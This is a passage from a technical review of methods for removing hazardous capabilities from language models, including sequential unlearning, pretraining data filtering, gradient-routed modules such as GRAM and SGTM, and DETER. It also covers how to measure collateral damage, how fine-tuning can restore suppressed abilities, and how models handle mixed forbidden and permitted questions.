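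Their method, TFR-Net, leaves the weights fixed and turns channels down. For each request, it estimates how much every channel contributes to the forget set and to the retain set, and keeps a running record of these estimates. It suppresses channels that repeatedly score high for the forget set and ignores those that do so only once. It also partly reactivates suppressed channels that help retained tasks if their forget scores are low now and were low in the past. If the retained loss rises beyond a set tolerance, TFR-Net cancels the whole update.

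Wu and colleagues ran three sequences of 20 requests on LLaMA-7B. One sequence removed arithmetic problems, one removed science questions from OpenBookQA, and one removed yes/no reading questions from BoolQ. These targets are closer to abilities than those in the other tests here. The set of channels most relevant to the target changed greatly over each sequence, and few of the original channels remained in it by the last requests. However, each request contained only eight examples, so some of the change could reflect differences between the examples rather than a shift of the same work to other channels.

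Removing the historical record from the method gives a more direct test, but the effect was small. Without it, final accuracy on the forgotten material was 4% instead of 0% for arithmetic, 29% instead of 27% for science, and 59% instead of 55% for reading. With 100 questions per test, differences of this size could be noise. Resurfacing is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

The experiments also had a different goal from capability suppression. Wu and colleagues wanted the model to forget particular arithmetic problems and still solve others, so they counted new arithmetic problems as a retained task. When they removed the part of TFR-Net that protects retained tasks, accuracy after 20 requests was 0% on both the forgotten and the new problems. Accuracy was 78% on BoolQ and 35% on OpenBookQA, close to the levels after five requests. They treat this as a failure, but a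 developer who wanted to suppress arithmetic would call it a success, although no sequence of requests went on to target a second ability.

The loss of an ability can also be sudden. Under gradient ascent, accuracy on the arithmetic problems the model was meant to forget averaged about 82% after 5, 10 and 15 requests, then fell to 8% after 20. A developer who tested the model only after the early requests would have concluded that the method had little effect.

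### Separating the material during a chain of news requests

Earlier evidence suggested that unlearning does less damage when a model represents the forget and retain sets differently. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to create that separation during unlearning. They add a *contrastive* term to an existing loss. For a forget example with internal representation $z$, a second version $z^+$ (a paraphrase, or the same text with some activations switched off) and a retained example $z^-$, the term is proportional to

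$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos(z, z^+) - \cos(z, z^-)}{\tau}\right).$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds. Lowering the term pulls the two versions of the forget example together and pushes them away from retained text.

They then made a model forget BBC news articles in four consecutive requests. The model's score on retained knowledge fell by 37.1% with SimNPO alone and by 3.0% with the contrastive term added. But with the term, forgetting also became weaker from one request to the next, which could account for part of the difference. A comparison at equal forgetting would show how much of the improvement remains.

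Tang and Khanna distinguished between the two explanations for a single request about invented authors. They trained a model with only the contrastive term and the retain loss, then applied ordinary SimNPO. The combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO alone with the same total training. Separation therefore seems to help in itself, though this result doesn't show that the benefit lasts through a sequence of requests.

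### When order matters, and whether a joint run costs less

Sequences of requests seem to do more damage when neighbouring requests are similar. Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated requests to suppress news articles and Harry Potter books. Suppressing a book after news reduced general performance only slightly, and by less than suppressing one book after another. With the competing methods, returning to news for the third request caused a significant drop, which the researchers attribute to the first news request. Some of this drop could be due to the request's position in the sequence, since a third request may do more harm than a second whatever it contains.

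For abilities, this suggests that order matters little when the targets barely affect each other, such as virology and hacking. It may matter more for related targets when suppressing one weakens the other but not the reverse. If biology and chemistry were related in this way, a developer could suppress biology first and then train on chemistry only as far as its test score requires. Belieni and colleagues gave every method the requests in the same order, so their results can't show whether order matters. A proper test would suppress the same two abilities in both orders and in one joint run, then compare the damage at equal suppression.

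Wuerkaixi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of joint and sequential unlearning in another experiment. After each new request, they compared the sequentially trained model with one trained to forget all the material so far in a single run, matching the two on how much they had forgotten. As requests accumulated, general performance declined mildly under joint unlearning and much more steeply under sequential unlearning. This favours a joint run when the developer has the choice, although the targets were again pieces of text, not abilities.

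If the targets arrive over time, a joint run needs more computation than a sequence, because the developer has to start again whenever a new target appears. For $K$ targets, the developer trains on $K(K+1)/2$ forget sets with repeated joint runs and $K$ with a sequence. With three abilities that is six forget sets instead of three, a small difference compared with the computation used in pretraining. With 300 deletion requests it is 45,150 instead of 300, which is why research on privacy and copyright concentrates on sequences. A developer with a handful of dangerous abilities to suppress can usually repeat the joint run if it has kept the original weights and every forget set.

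## Separating the abilities during pretraining

Most methods described so far start from a model that has already learned the target capabilities. A developer who controls pretraining can instead keep the relevant text out of training, or make the model store what it learns from that text in parts that are easy to remove. Either way, the developer has to choose the targets before training begins and sort a very large amount of text by subject.

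### Leaving the text out

*Data filtering* removes text about a target from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The stricter filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A milder version passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use hazardous information that a user put in the prompt.

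Filters also remove useful text. In one setting, the team's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. This gives a better trade-off between suppression and collateral loss, and the advantage grows with model size. They still call filtering a blunt instrument, because their classifier finds tokens about a subject, whether or not those tokens directly improve a dangerous ability.

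A developer who wants one model without virology, cybersecurity and chemistry can filter all three subjects out of the training data and train once. But each combination of capabilities needs its own pretraining run, so offering every combination takes eight runs for three capabilities and sixteen for four.

### Reading a compute ratio

Small models score near chance on hard questions, so most experiments on pretraining measure loss instead of accuracy. Loss is difficult to compare across subjects, because lowering it by 0.1 takes far more training near the end of a run than near the beginning. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. Let $S(\ell)$ be the number of steps after which an ordinary model, trained on all the text, reaches loss $\ell$ on a given domain. If the modified model ends with loss $\ell$ and the ordinary model with $\ell_0$, the *compute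 ratio* is

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{S(\ell)}{S(\ell_0)}.$$

To find $S$, they measure the ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training, fit the curve $A(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$ to the results, and invert the fitted curve. Here $s$ is the number of steps.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and a modified model has a compute ratio of 0.6 on virology. The modified model then predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60,000 steps. The difference in loss may be small. If the ordinary model's loss after $s$ steps is proportional to $s^{-0.1}$ and ends at 2.50, it was 2.63 after 60,000 steps, only 5% higher. The modified model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test might therefore barely differ from the ordinary model's, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that it answers 60% as many questions correctly or has lost 40% of its ability.

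A filtered model is a more realistic standard for a target's ratio than the ideal of 0. Even a model trained on no text about the target scores well above 0, because it learns grammar and common vocabulary from general text. The ratio for general text also matters, since a model that is bad at everything will have a low ratio on the target too.

### Sending gradients to a removable part

In *gradient routing*, the model learns from text about the target, but only a chosen part of the network changes in response. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing an activation $a$ with

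$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a),$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. The output is the same for every $m$. With $m = 1$ the gradient passes through as usual, and with $m = 0$ the weights behind that activation receive no update through it. The developer sets $m$ according to the text, and deletes the chosen part after training.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on general text. The effect became selective only after the team fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and then on two virology examples for 20 steps. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text.

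*Selective gradient masking* (SGTM) is a stricter version, which the graded-entanglement experiment described earlier also used. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. The label on a text determines how the model trains on it:

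| Text | Active weights | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only those reserved for biology |
| Labelled as something else | All except those reserved for biology | All except those reserved for biology |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues compared this with two filters. One removed only biology, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Expressed as compute ratios, the results were:

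| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Filter all four subjects | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM on biology | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The two filters allow a comparison between suppressing biology alone and suppressing it together with its three neighbours. Filtering only biology also slightly weakened the neighbours, and filtering them as well suppressed biology very slightly more. General knowledge improved in both filtered models because the freed training time went to other subjects. SGTM suppressed biology most, but it damaged the neighbouring subjects more than filtering only biology did. Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve through ordinary models of four sizes, so these ratios aren't comparable with those of Roland and colleagues.

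SGTM has a drawback for a developer who wants to offer biology capabilities to some users. With the reserved weights still in place, the model's ratio on biology was only 0.15, because biology articles could change only a small part of the network. Letting these articles also change some of the shared weights raised the ratio considerably.

### How GRAM trains a module for each domain

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues introduced in July 2026, extends the idea to several domains. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and one small module per domain, typically a tenth as wide as the core. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

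$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $E_1$ is the core, which is always on, $E_i$ is the module for domain $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. After training, the developer chooses a capability profile by setting each $m_i$. To keep only virology out of the four domains, the developer turns off the other three modules, which suppresses three capabilities at once.

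Training handles batches of general text and domain text differently. For general text, the core is active, and with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ ("core robustness") one randomly chosen module is also active. Training then updates all the active parts, so the core learns to work with or without a module adding to its output.

When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. Training always updates the virology module, but it updates the core only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ ("auxiliary spread"). At $p_{\text{as}} = 0$ the core learns nothing from virology text, and at $p_{\text{as}} = 1$ it learns from every virology batch. Another setting, $p_{\text{af}}$ ("auxiliary factor"), multiplies how often the program samples a domain's text. At $p_{\text{af}} = 3$ the program samples that text three times as often as its share of the data would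 imply, and uses less general text to keep the total computation the same.

### Children's stories with removable topics

In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million weights on about 2 million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. They made four topics removable: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Each tested profile suppressed either all four or all but one.

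They compared GRAM with five other methods. Two train a model on general stories and then fine-tune it on each topic, one with a low-rank adapter and the other with a complete copy of the model. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on the forget set. DEMix also has a module for each topic, but no large core that all topics share. The table gives average compute ratios.

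| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Suppressed topics | Suppressed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapter per topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copy per topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matched filtering on every measure, with one training run instead of five. DEMix had by far the lowest ratio on suppressed topics, but only because it learned very little about anything. The adapters' lower ratio on those topics may also be partly due to weaker general performance.

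The ratio of 0.78 for filtering means that a model trained without any stories from a suppressed topic predicted such stories about as well as the ordinary model did after 78% of its training. Most of what a model needs to learn to predict a simple story about aliens can also be learned from simple stories about other things. The difference is clearer in the text the models write. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

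Roland and colleagues also varied the two probabilities on this data. Raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it raised the ratio on suppressed topics from 0.69 to 0.89 because the core had learned more about them. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ was 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ was 1, the core relied on the modules, and the ratio with all of them off fell to 0.79. They recommend values of 0.3 to 0.5 for $p_{\text{as}}$ and 0.2 to 0.5 for $p_{\text{cr}}$.

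### From four targets to twenty, and to millions

The same team then increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. General performance stayed near 0.88 and performance on retained topics stayed between 0.89 and 0.91, so adding modules didn't visibly harm either. The 0.88 isn't comparable with the earlier 0.94, because removable topics now made up a fixed 20% of the training text.

Suppression became somewhat weaker. The ratios on suppressed topics were between 0.65 and 0.74 and rose modestly as topics were added. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of text per topic. The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from interference between targets, because the number of topics and the text per topic changed together.

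One module per target becomes impractical when there are millions of targets. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a possible target. In every feed-forward layer, 500 neurons are active for all text, and each article also activates its own random set of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Facts that occur in only one article mostly end up in that article's set, while facts that many articles share end up in the common neurons. To suppress an article, the developer turns off that article's set. In tests, this removed most of the facts unique to an article and preserved the shared ones.

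These targets are facts rather than abilities, but the design shows how the effects of permanent removals can accumulate. Two articles share 1.25 neurons on average, so deleting one article's neurons barely affects another. Deleting the neurons of 80 random articles would remove about 63% of the pool, and every other article would lose about the same fraction of its own neurons. A developer with many targets would therefore have to leave the neurons in place and control which sets the model can activate. This hides the facts only from people who don't have the weights.

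### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

GRAM's main test used more realistic domains and a model with 800 million weights. The general text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The four removable domains were virology papers, computer security papers, nuclear physics papers and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private software. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

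GRAM and the separate adapters both had results close to those of filtering on general text, retained domains and suppressed domains, but filtering took five times as much computation for five profiles. Turning off a module mostly made specialist terms harder to predict, such as "fission" and "scission" for nuclear physics. The developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increased, performance on the domain rose steadily to nearly the ordinary model's level (0.98 for virology), and general performance stayed flat.

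GRAM performed about as well on virology with all four domains on as with only virology on, so suppressing the other three had almost no effect on virology performance. With adapters, however, switching on all four meant adding their outputs, and performance fell in every domain, the same problem described earlier for merged adapters.

But GRAM's modules had never trained together either, and Roland and colleagues can't yet clearly explain why the modules combine better. A smaller experiment suggests the modules' structure isn't the reason. When the team built the modules as low-rank adapters but trained them with GRAM's procedure, the compute ratios were similar to those of ordinary GRAM modules. The setting may also have favoured adapters overall, because each had only a small amount of text to learn.

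These results don't measure interference between the targets, which would also require profiles with only one module off.

The four domains also have little in common. Virology and chemistry would be harder to separate, and so would offensive and defensive cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a target overlaps heavily with something the developer wants to keep. The cybersecurity score measures how well the model predicts research papers, and a model could get worse at that and still be able to break into a network.

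### When half of the labels are missing

Labels for a whole pretraining corpus are expensive and often wrong, so Roland and colleagues repeated the test with half of the labels hidden. They used models with 400 million weights and suppressed all four domains. Filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned from the unlabelled virology papers. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and let all the weights change.

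The average compute ratio on the suppressed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. To get this result, the team had to make each module an eighth of its usual width and the core 5% narrower.

Cloud and colleagues call the likely mechanism *absorption*. After training on labelled papers, the virology module also helps to predict unlabelled ones. This leaves smaller errors, so the core receives a weaker gradient. Shilov and colleagues found supporting evidence in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, removing the reserved weights left the model only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish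 tokens. This leakage decreased as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, although all are tiny models.

### Larger models and an odd result at 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and suppressing the other three domains. Filtering, GRAM and the adapters all suppressed the three domains more strongly as models grew. They attribute this to small models mostly learning general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn specialist material that general text doesn't contain.

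The 5-billion-weight GRAM model was unexpectedly good at virology. The team traces this to a change in how it added up gradients from small batches before each training step. In the smaller runs, the original method diluted the modules' updates, so the team compensated by sampling domain text three or four times as often. For the largest run, it switched to a method that keeps each module's gradients separate but left the extra sampling in place, so the virology module received more training than intended.

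A check at 200 million weights fits this explanation. With no extra sampling, the new method raised the ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left suppressed domains at about 0.70. However, the team didn't repeat the largest run with corrected settings, and the "expected" value on its chart is a guess. The team also ran each method only once at 2 billion weights and once at 5 billion, so the trend is least certain at the sizes that matter most.

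### Recovery after fine-tuning

To test how easily the suppressed domains could be restored, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a suppressed domain and recorded its best result. At 800 million weights, GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but most of MaxEnt's suppression was reversed. The story results in the table show the same pattern, with MaxEnt returning to 0.98.

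Resistance also appeared to grow with model size, but the test was weaker for larger models because the attacker's text stayed at half a million tokens. That is more than a fifth of a domain's training text for a model with 50 million weights, and about 0.2% for one with 5 billion. An attacker with more text could restore more of the ability.

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens of biology text after either SGTM or filtering out four subjects, 85 million after filtering out biology alone, and 13 million after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

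Gradient routing has an advantage over the rank-limited networks described earlier, in which anyone with the weights can restore the full rank. A developer can delete GRAM's modules before publishing a model, so a user would have to teach it the missing domain again. But Roland and colleagues tested only pretrained models. They don't know whether instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, or reinforcement learning from human feedback would strengthen or weaken the separation. Commercial assistants go through such training, which could teach the core some of what the modules were meant to contain.

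### Suppressing a target throughout pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the text that a filter discards to push the model away from the target while it is still learning everything else. Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content, and removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of all tokens were gone. Training then continued on the remaining text, with one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

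Earlier experiments showed that gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but in DETER, the ordinary training steps between ascent steps keep rebuilding general abilities. To test the result, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted the papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Weights in the model | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
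|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

The side effects in the largest model were modest. Compared with an unfiltered model, its loss on general text rose by 0.01. Its loss on the correct answers to test questions rose by 4.09 for medicine and 0.59 for biology, against 1.27 and 0.44 with filtering alone. The suppression steps had a weaker setting in the largest model than in the others, so the column doesn't fully isolate the effect of model size.

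Every model recovered, and 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. With filtering alone, recovery took 0.10 million tokens in this test and 85 million in the biology test of Shilov and colleagues, so recovery figures from different experiments can't be compared directly. One likely reason for the difference is that Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that restored performance fastest. Another is that the unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so a little training on PubMed's style may have been enough for the filtered model to match it.

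Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, rather than at the beginning, made medicine harder to restore, but in the 521-million-weight model it also did more damage to biology. Separating the optimiser's running averages of past gradients mattered even more. DETER keeps one set of averages for ordinary steps and another for suppression. When the smallest model used a single set for both, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, with no gain in resistance. GRAM likewise gives every module its own optimiser.

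Unlike GRAM, DETER produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities. It has been applied only to medicine. A developer could extend it by using three of every 50 training steps for suppression, one each for virology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which would raise the extra computation to about 6%. The targets could then interfere with one another, as in a joint unlearning run, and the ordinary steps would have to repair damage from three kinds of suppression instead of one.

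## Which other tasks lose accuracy, and what an average score hides

MMLU has 57 subjects. If four of them each lose 20 points after suppression and the rest lose none, the average over subjects falls by 4 × 20 / 57, or 1.4 points. A developer could report that the model performs about as well as the original, although it is much worse in four fields. An average over questions can hide even more, because subjects differ in size. If each of the four has 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions, the score falls by less than 0.6 points. The MMLU average similarly hid most of the damage that CUT did to virology.

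The loss that an average score hides grows with the number of targets. Suppose that suppressing three targets lowers accuracy by 20 points in four different neighbouring subjects per target. Twelve subjects, more than a fifth of the test, are much worse, but the average falls by only 4.2 points. The average would fall by the same amount if every subject lost 4.2 points, or if the targets shared neighbours and six subjects lost 40 points each. A developer who tolerates a fall in the average of 1.5 points per target would accept all three models.

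Gains in other subjects can cancel the fall in the average. Training on retained text may slightly raise accuracy in some subjects, and a gain of 1.5 points in each of the other 53 would roughly offset a loss of 20 points in each of four. A developer should therefore publish the change in every subject and leave the targets out of any average.

### How far the damage spreads

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how damage changes with distance from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, starting from the same model each time, and measured perplexity on the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on other topics. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table shows the results of gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

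| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Quiz accuracy before (%) | Quiz accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

The damage was smaller on topics less related to the forget set, but it never disappeared. Loss on unrelated topics rose about 54% as much as loss on the forget set. In the quiz, accuracy fell nearly as much on unrelated topics as on the forget set's own topic, so a developer who tested only closely related topics would have missed much of the harm. Some topics were also more easily damaged than others, whatever the model had to forget.

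Gradient ascent is an extreme case because this version had no retain loss. Su and colleagues also tried NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions, but with a lower score for the correct word. These two methods raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%, and the layers still ranked in the same order.

Perplexity on unrelated topics more than doubled while quiz accuracy fell by less than 3 points. A model can still score well on multiple-choice questions after becoming much worse at predicting text, so developers should also check perplexity, which revealed the damage from SCALPEL's language-generation adapter. Su and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ko and others, which found that unlearning can cause damage that MMLU doesn't detect.

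Only one set of passages was unlearned in each model, so the effect of unlearning several can only be extrapolated. If the increases in loss were additive, unlearning two sets this way would multiply perplexity on a third, unrelated topic by 2.42², or about 5.9. That is a larger increase than unlearning one set causes on the set itself.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage without running any unlearning. For a forget set $f$ and another set of texts $e$, they predict the ratio

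$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity on } e \text{ after} / \text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity on } f \text{ after} / \text{before})}.$$

A value of 0 means that $e$ is unharmed, and 1 means that it is harmed as much as the forget set. The predictors are standard regression models that use no gradients. Their 80 inputs include the length and variety of the texts in each set and how similar the two sets are. The most informative input was the distance between the average positions of the two sets in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Greater distance meant less damage. Forget sets made up of long passages that closely resemble each other tended to cause more damage.

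On a topic left out of their training, the best of three predictors explained 58% to 89% of the variation, depending on the model and the unlearning method. These figures somewhat overstate how accurate the predictions would be in practice, because the best predictor differed from case to case and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the predictions rank the risks. It reports rank correlations of up to 0.93 in one place, and 0.54 to 0.59 in another for what appears to be the same procedure on Llama. If the lower figures are right, a developer could still use the predictions to decide what to test first, but they wouldn't be accurate enough to justify skipping any tests.

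A developer with several targets should run the predictor on each forget set separately. Pooling virology and cybersecurity texts gives an average position between the two subjects that may be close to neither, so the prediction could miss the neighbours of both.

### Protecting the harmless side of a dual-use field

A developer who knows which abilities are at risk can try to shield them. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, attempts this for fields where harmful and harmless work share much of their knowledge, such as finding a software flaw to exploit it and finding it to repair it. The method starts with 2,076 harmless questions, each the counterpart of a harmful one. It runs them through the model, records the inputs to one matrix in each of the last quarter of the layers, and finds the main directions of those inputs,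 $V$. Then it trains a low-rank adapter by gradient ascent on cybersecurity passages, with the change to each matrix restricted to

$$\Delta W = BA\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

COP uses the same projection to protect earlier suppressions, but here the protected directions come from harmless questions. A second version skips the training and subtracts the main directions of the hazardous text, again only the part that lies outside the protected directions.

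Cybersecurity was the only target, and the four models had 3 to 4 billion weights. In three of them, accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell by at most 2.1 points at the main setting, which protects 95% of the squared size of the harmless inputs. The change in Qwen3.5-4B was in how often it complied with harmful requests, which fell from 22.5% to 3.9%.

Only the fourth model, Granite-4.2-3B, lost much of its cybersecurity knowledge. The table gives its results with the adapter, in percent.

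| Share of harmless input protected | Cybersecurity (target) | MMLU | Harmless questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.4 | 52.4 | 99.6 |
| 90% | 28.5 | 32.4 | 99.8 |
| 95% | 28.1 | 32.3 | 99.8 |
| 99% | 33.3 | 43.3 | 99.6 |

The last column, which Ronchetti calls boundary accuracy, is the main evidence that harmless abilities survived. But it counts any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a wrong one. It rose slightly while MMLU fell by 20 points. In Qwen3.5-4B it also stayed unchanged under an adapter without the projection, so it can't show that the projection protected anything. The experiments therefore don't identify any neighbouring harmless ability that declined or was preserved. MMLU scores by subject might have done so, since the test covered all 57 subjects, but the paper gives only the average.

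Protecting more directions reduced the damage to Granite, but it reduced suppression about as much, so it barely changed how selective the suppression was. At the 95% setting, the model lost 77% of its above-chance score on cybersecurity and 73% of its above-chance score on MMLU. At the 99% setting, it lost 38% and 33%.

Suppressing several targets would make the shield harder to build, because each target has its own related harmless questions to protect. In a separate measurement, protecting 95% of the input from 500 harmless questions took up 27% of the available directions, and protecting 99% took up 59%. Related fields probably share many of these directions, but any they don't share further restrict the updates for every target.

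### When a retained test needs a suppressed ability

A model can lose accuracy on a retained task because the task requires a suppressed ability. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) studied which abilities ten common tests require. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, recall of stored facts and understanding how things relate to each other. For each ability, they ranked the feed-forward weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by how much they mattered to its questions and set the top 1% to zero. They then measured how much of its above-chance score the model lost on each test, using the same formula as normalised suppression.

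A test's name is a poor guide to which suppressions will affect its score. Each of the ten removals lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, by between 5% and 33%. Removing the understanding of relationships lowered it the most, and removing recall of stored facts lowered it by 27%. On GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, removing factual recall lowered the score more (9%) than removing quantitative reasoning did (6%).

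If the losses added up, removing just the four abilities with the largest effects on HumanEval would reduce the model's score to zero, although none of the four is a programming ability. The true loss would probably be smaller, since the sets of weights are likely to overlap, but a developer who removes several abilities can expect many of the removals to lower scores on broad tests.

These figures may overstate how specific the dependencies are. On MBPP, the other programming test, the ten losses were all between 9% and 13%, as one would expect if zeroing any important weights caused general damage. Kim and colleagues do not describe removing the same number of random weights for comparison. Removing an ability sometimes improved scores slightly. For example, removing factual recall improved the score on a test of logical reasoning.

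A developer can separate unavoidable losses from avoidable ones by labeling each question in a retained test according to whether it requires the target knowledge. Lower accuracy on the questions that require it is an unavoidable result of suppression, but lower accuracy on the others means the method has also damaged abilities it should have preserved.

### A forbidden and a permitted question in one prompt

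Benchmarks usually pose one question at a time, while a user may ask several at once. A medical student might want to know how a vaccine works and, in the same message, how a virus could escape it. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, tested whether unlearned models can answer one question and withhold the other. Each prompt combined a question about a forgotten invented author with one about a retained author, in both orders. The separability score is

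$$\max(R - F,\; 0),$$

where $R$ is the average quality of the answers to retained questions and $F$ is the average for forgotten ones. A score of 1 is ideal. A score of 0 can mean that the model answers everything or that it answers nothing, so $R$ and $F$ are worth reporting as well.

These results are for Llama-2-7B after it was trained to forget two of the 200 authors. All the methods also trained the model on answers it was meant to retain, and utility and forgetting were measured on single questions.

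| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Even predictions over all words | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Answering "I don't know" | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know", with protection for retained answers | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

The third method does very well on single questions but fails almost completely on mixed prompts. If a forgotten author appeared anywhere in the prompt, the answer about the retained author was as bad as the answer about the forgotten one. Models trained to say "I don't know" failed differently, because they had learned to handle only one question per prompt. They were more likely to answer the first of two forbidden questions than the second of two permitted ones. Jeung and colleagues report that training on mixed prompts greatly improved results, including on prompts with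 up to eight questions.

The experiment targeted facts about two people. If the targets were broad abilities, far more prompts would contain something forbidden, and each added target would increase their number. If 2% of messages touch on each of three targets and none touches on two, the model could also fail to answer the permitted part of 6% of messages. A test that asks one question per prompt would not detect this loss.

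### Judging a small change

A developer who publishes a score for every subject or test will find that some fall slightly, and has to decide which falls matter. Tang and Khanna checked their contrastive term on 13 general measures by comparing two versions of a model with 3 billion weights. Both had been made to forget invented authors, one with SimNPO alone and one with the term added. Neither version is the original model, so the comparison doesn't show how much unlearning itself lowered the scores. Eight scores were higher with the term and five were lower. The table shows five of the 13, in percent, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported changes and their standard errors.

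| Test | SimNPO | With contrastive term | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 59.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 to +1.4 |
| GSM8K | 64.4 | 65.4 | +1.0 | −2.7 to +4.7 |
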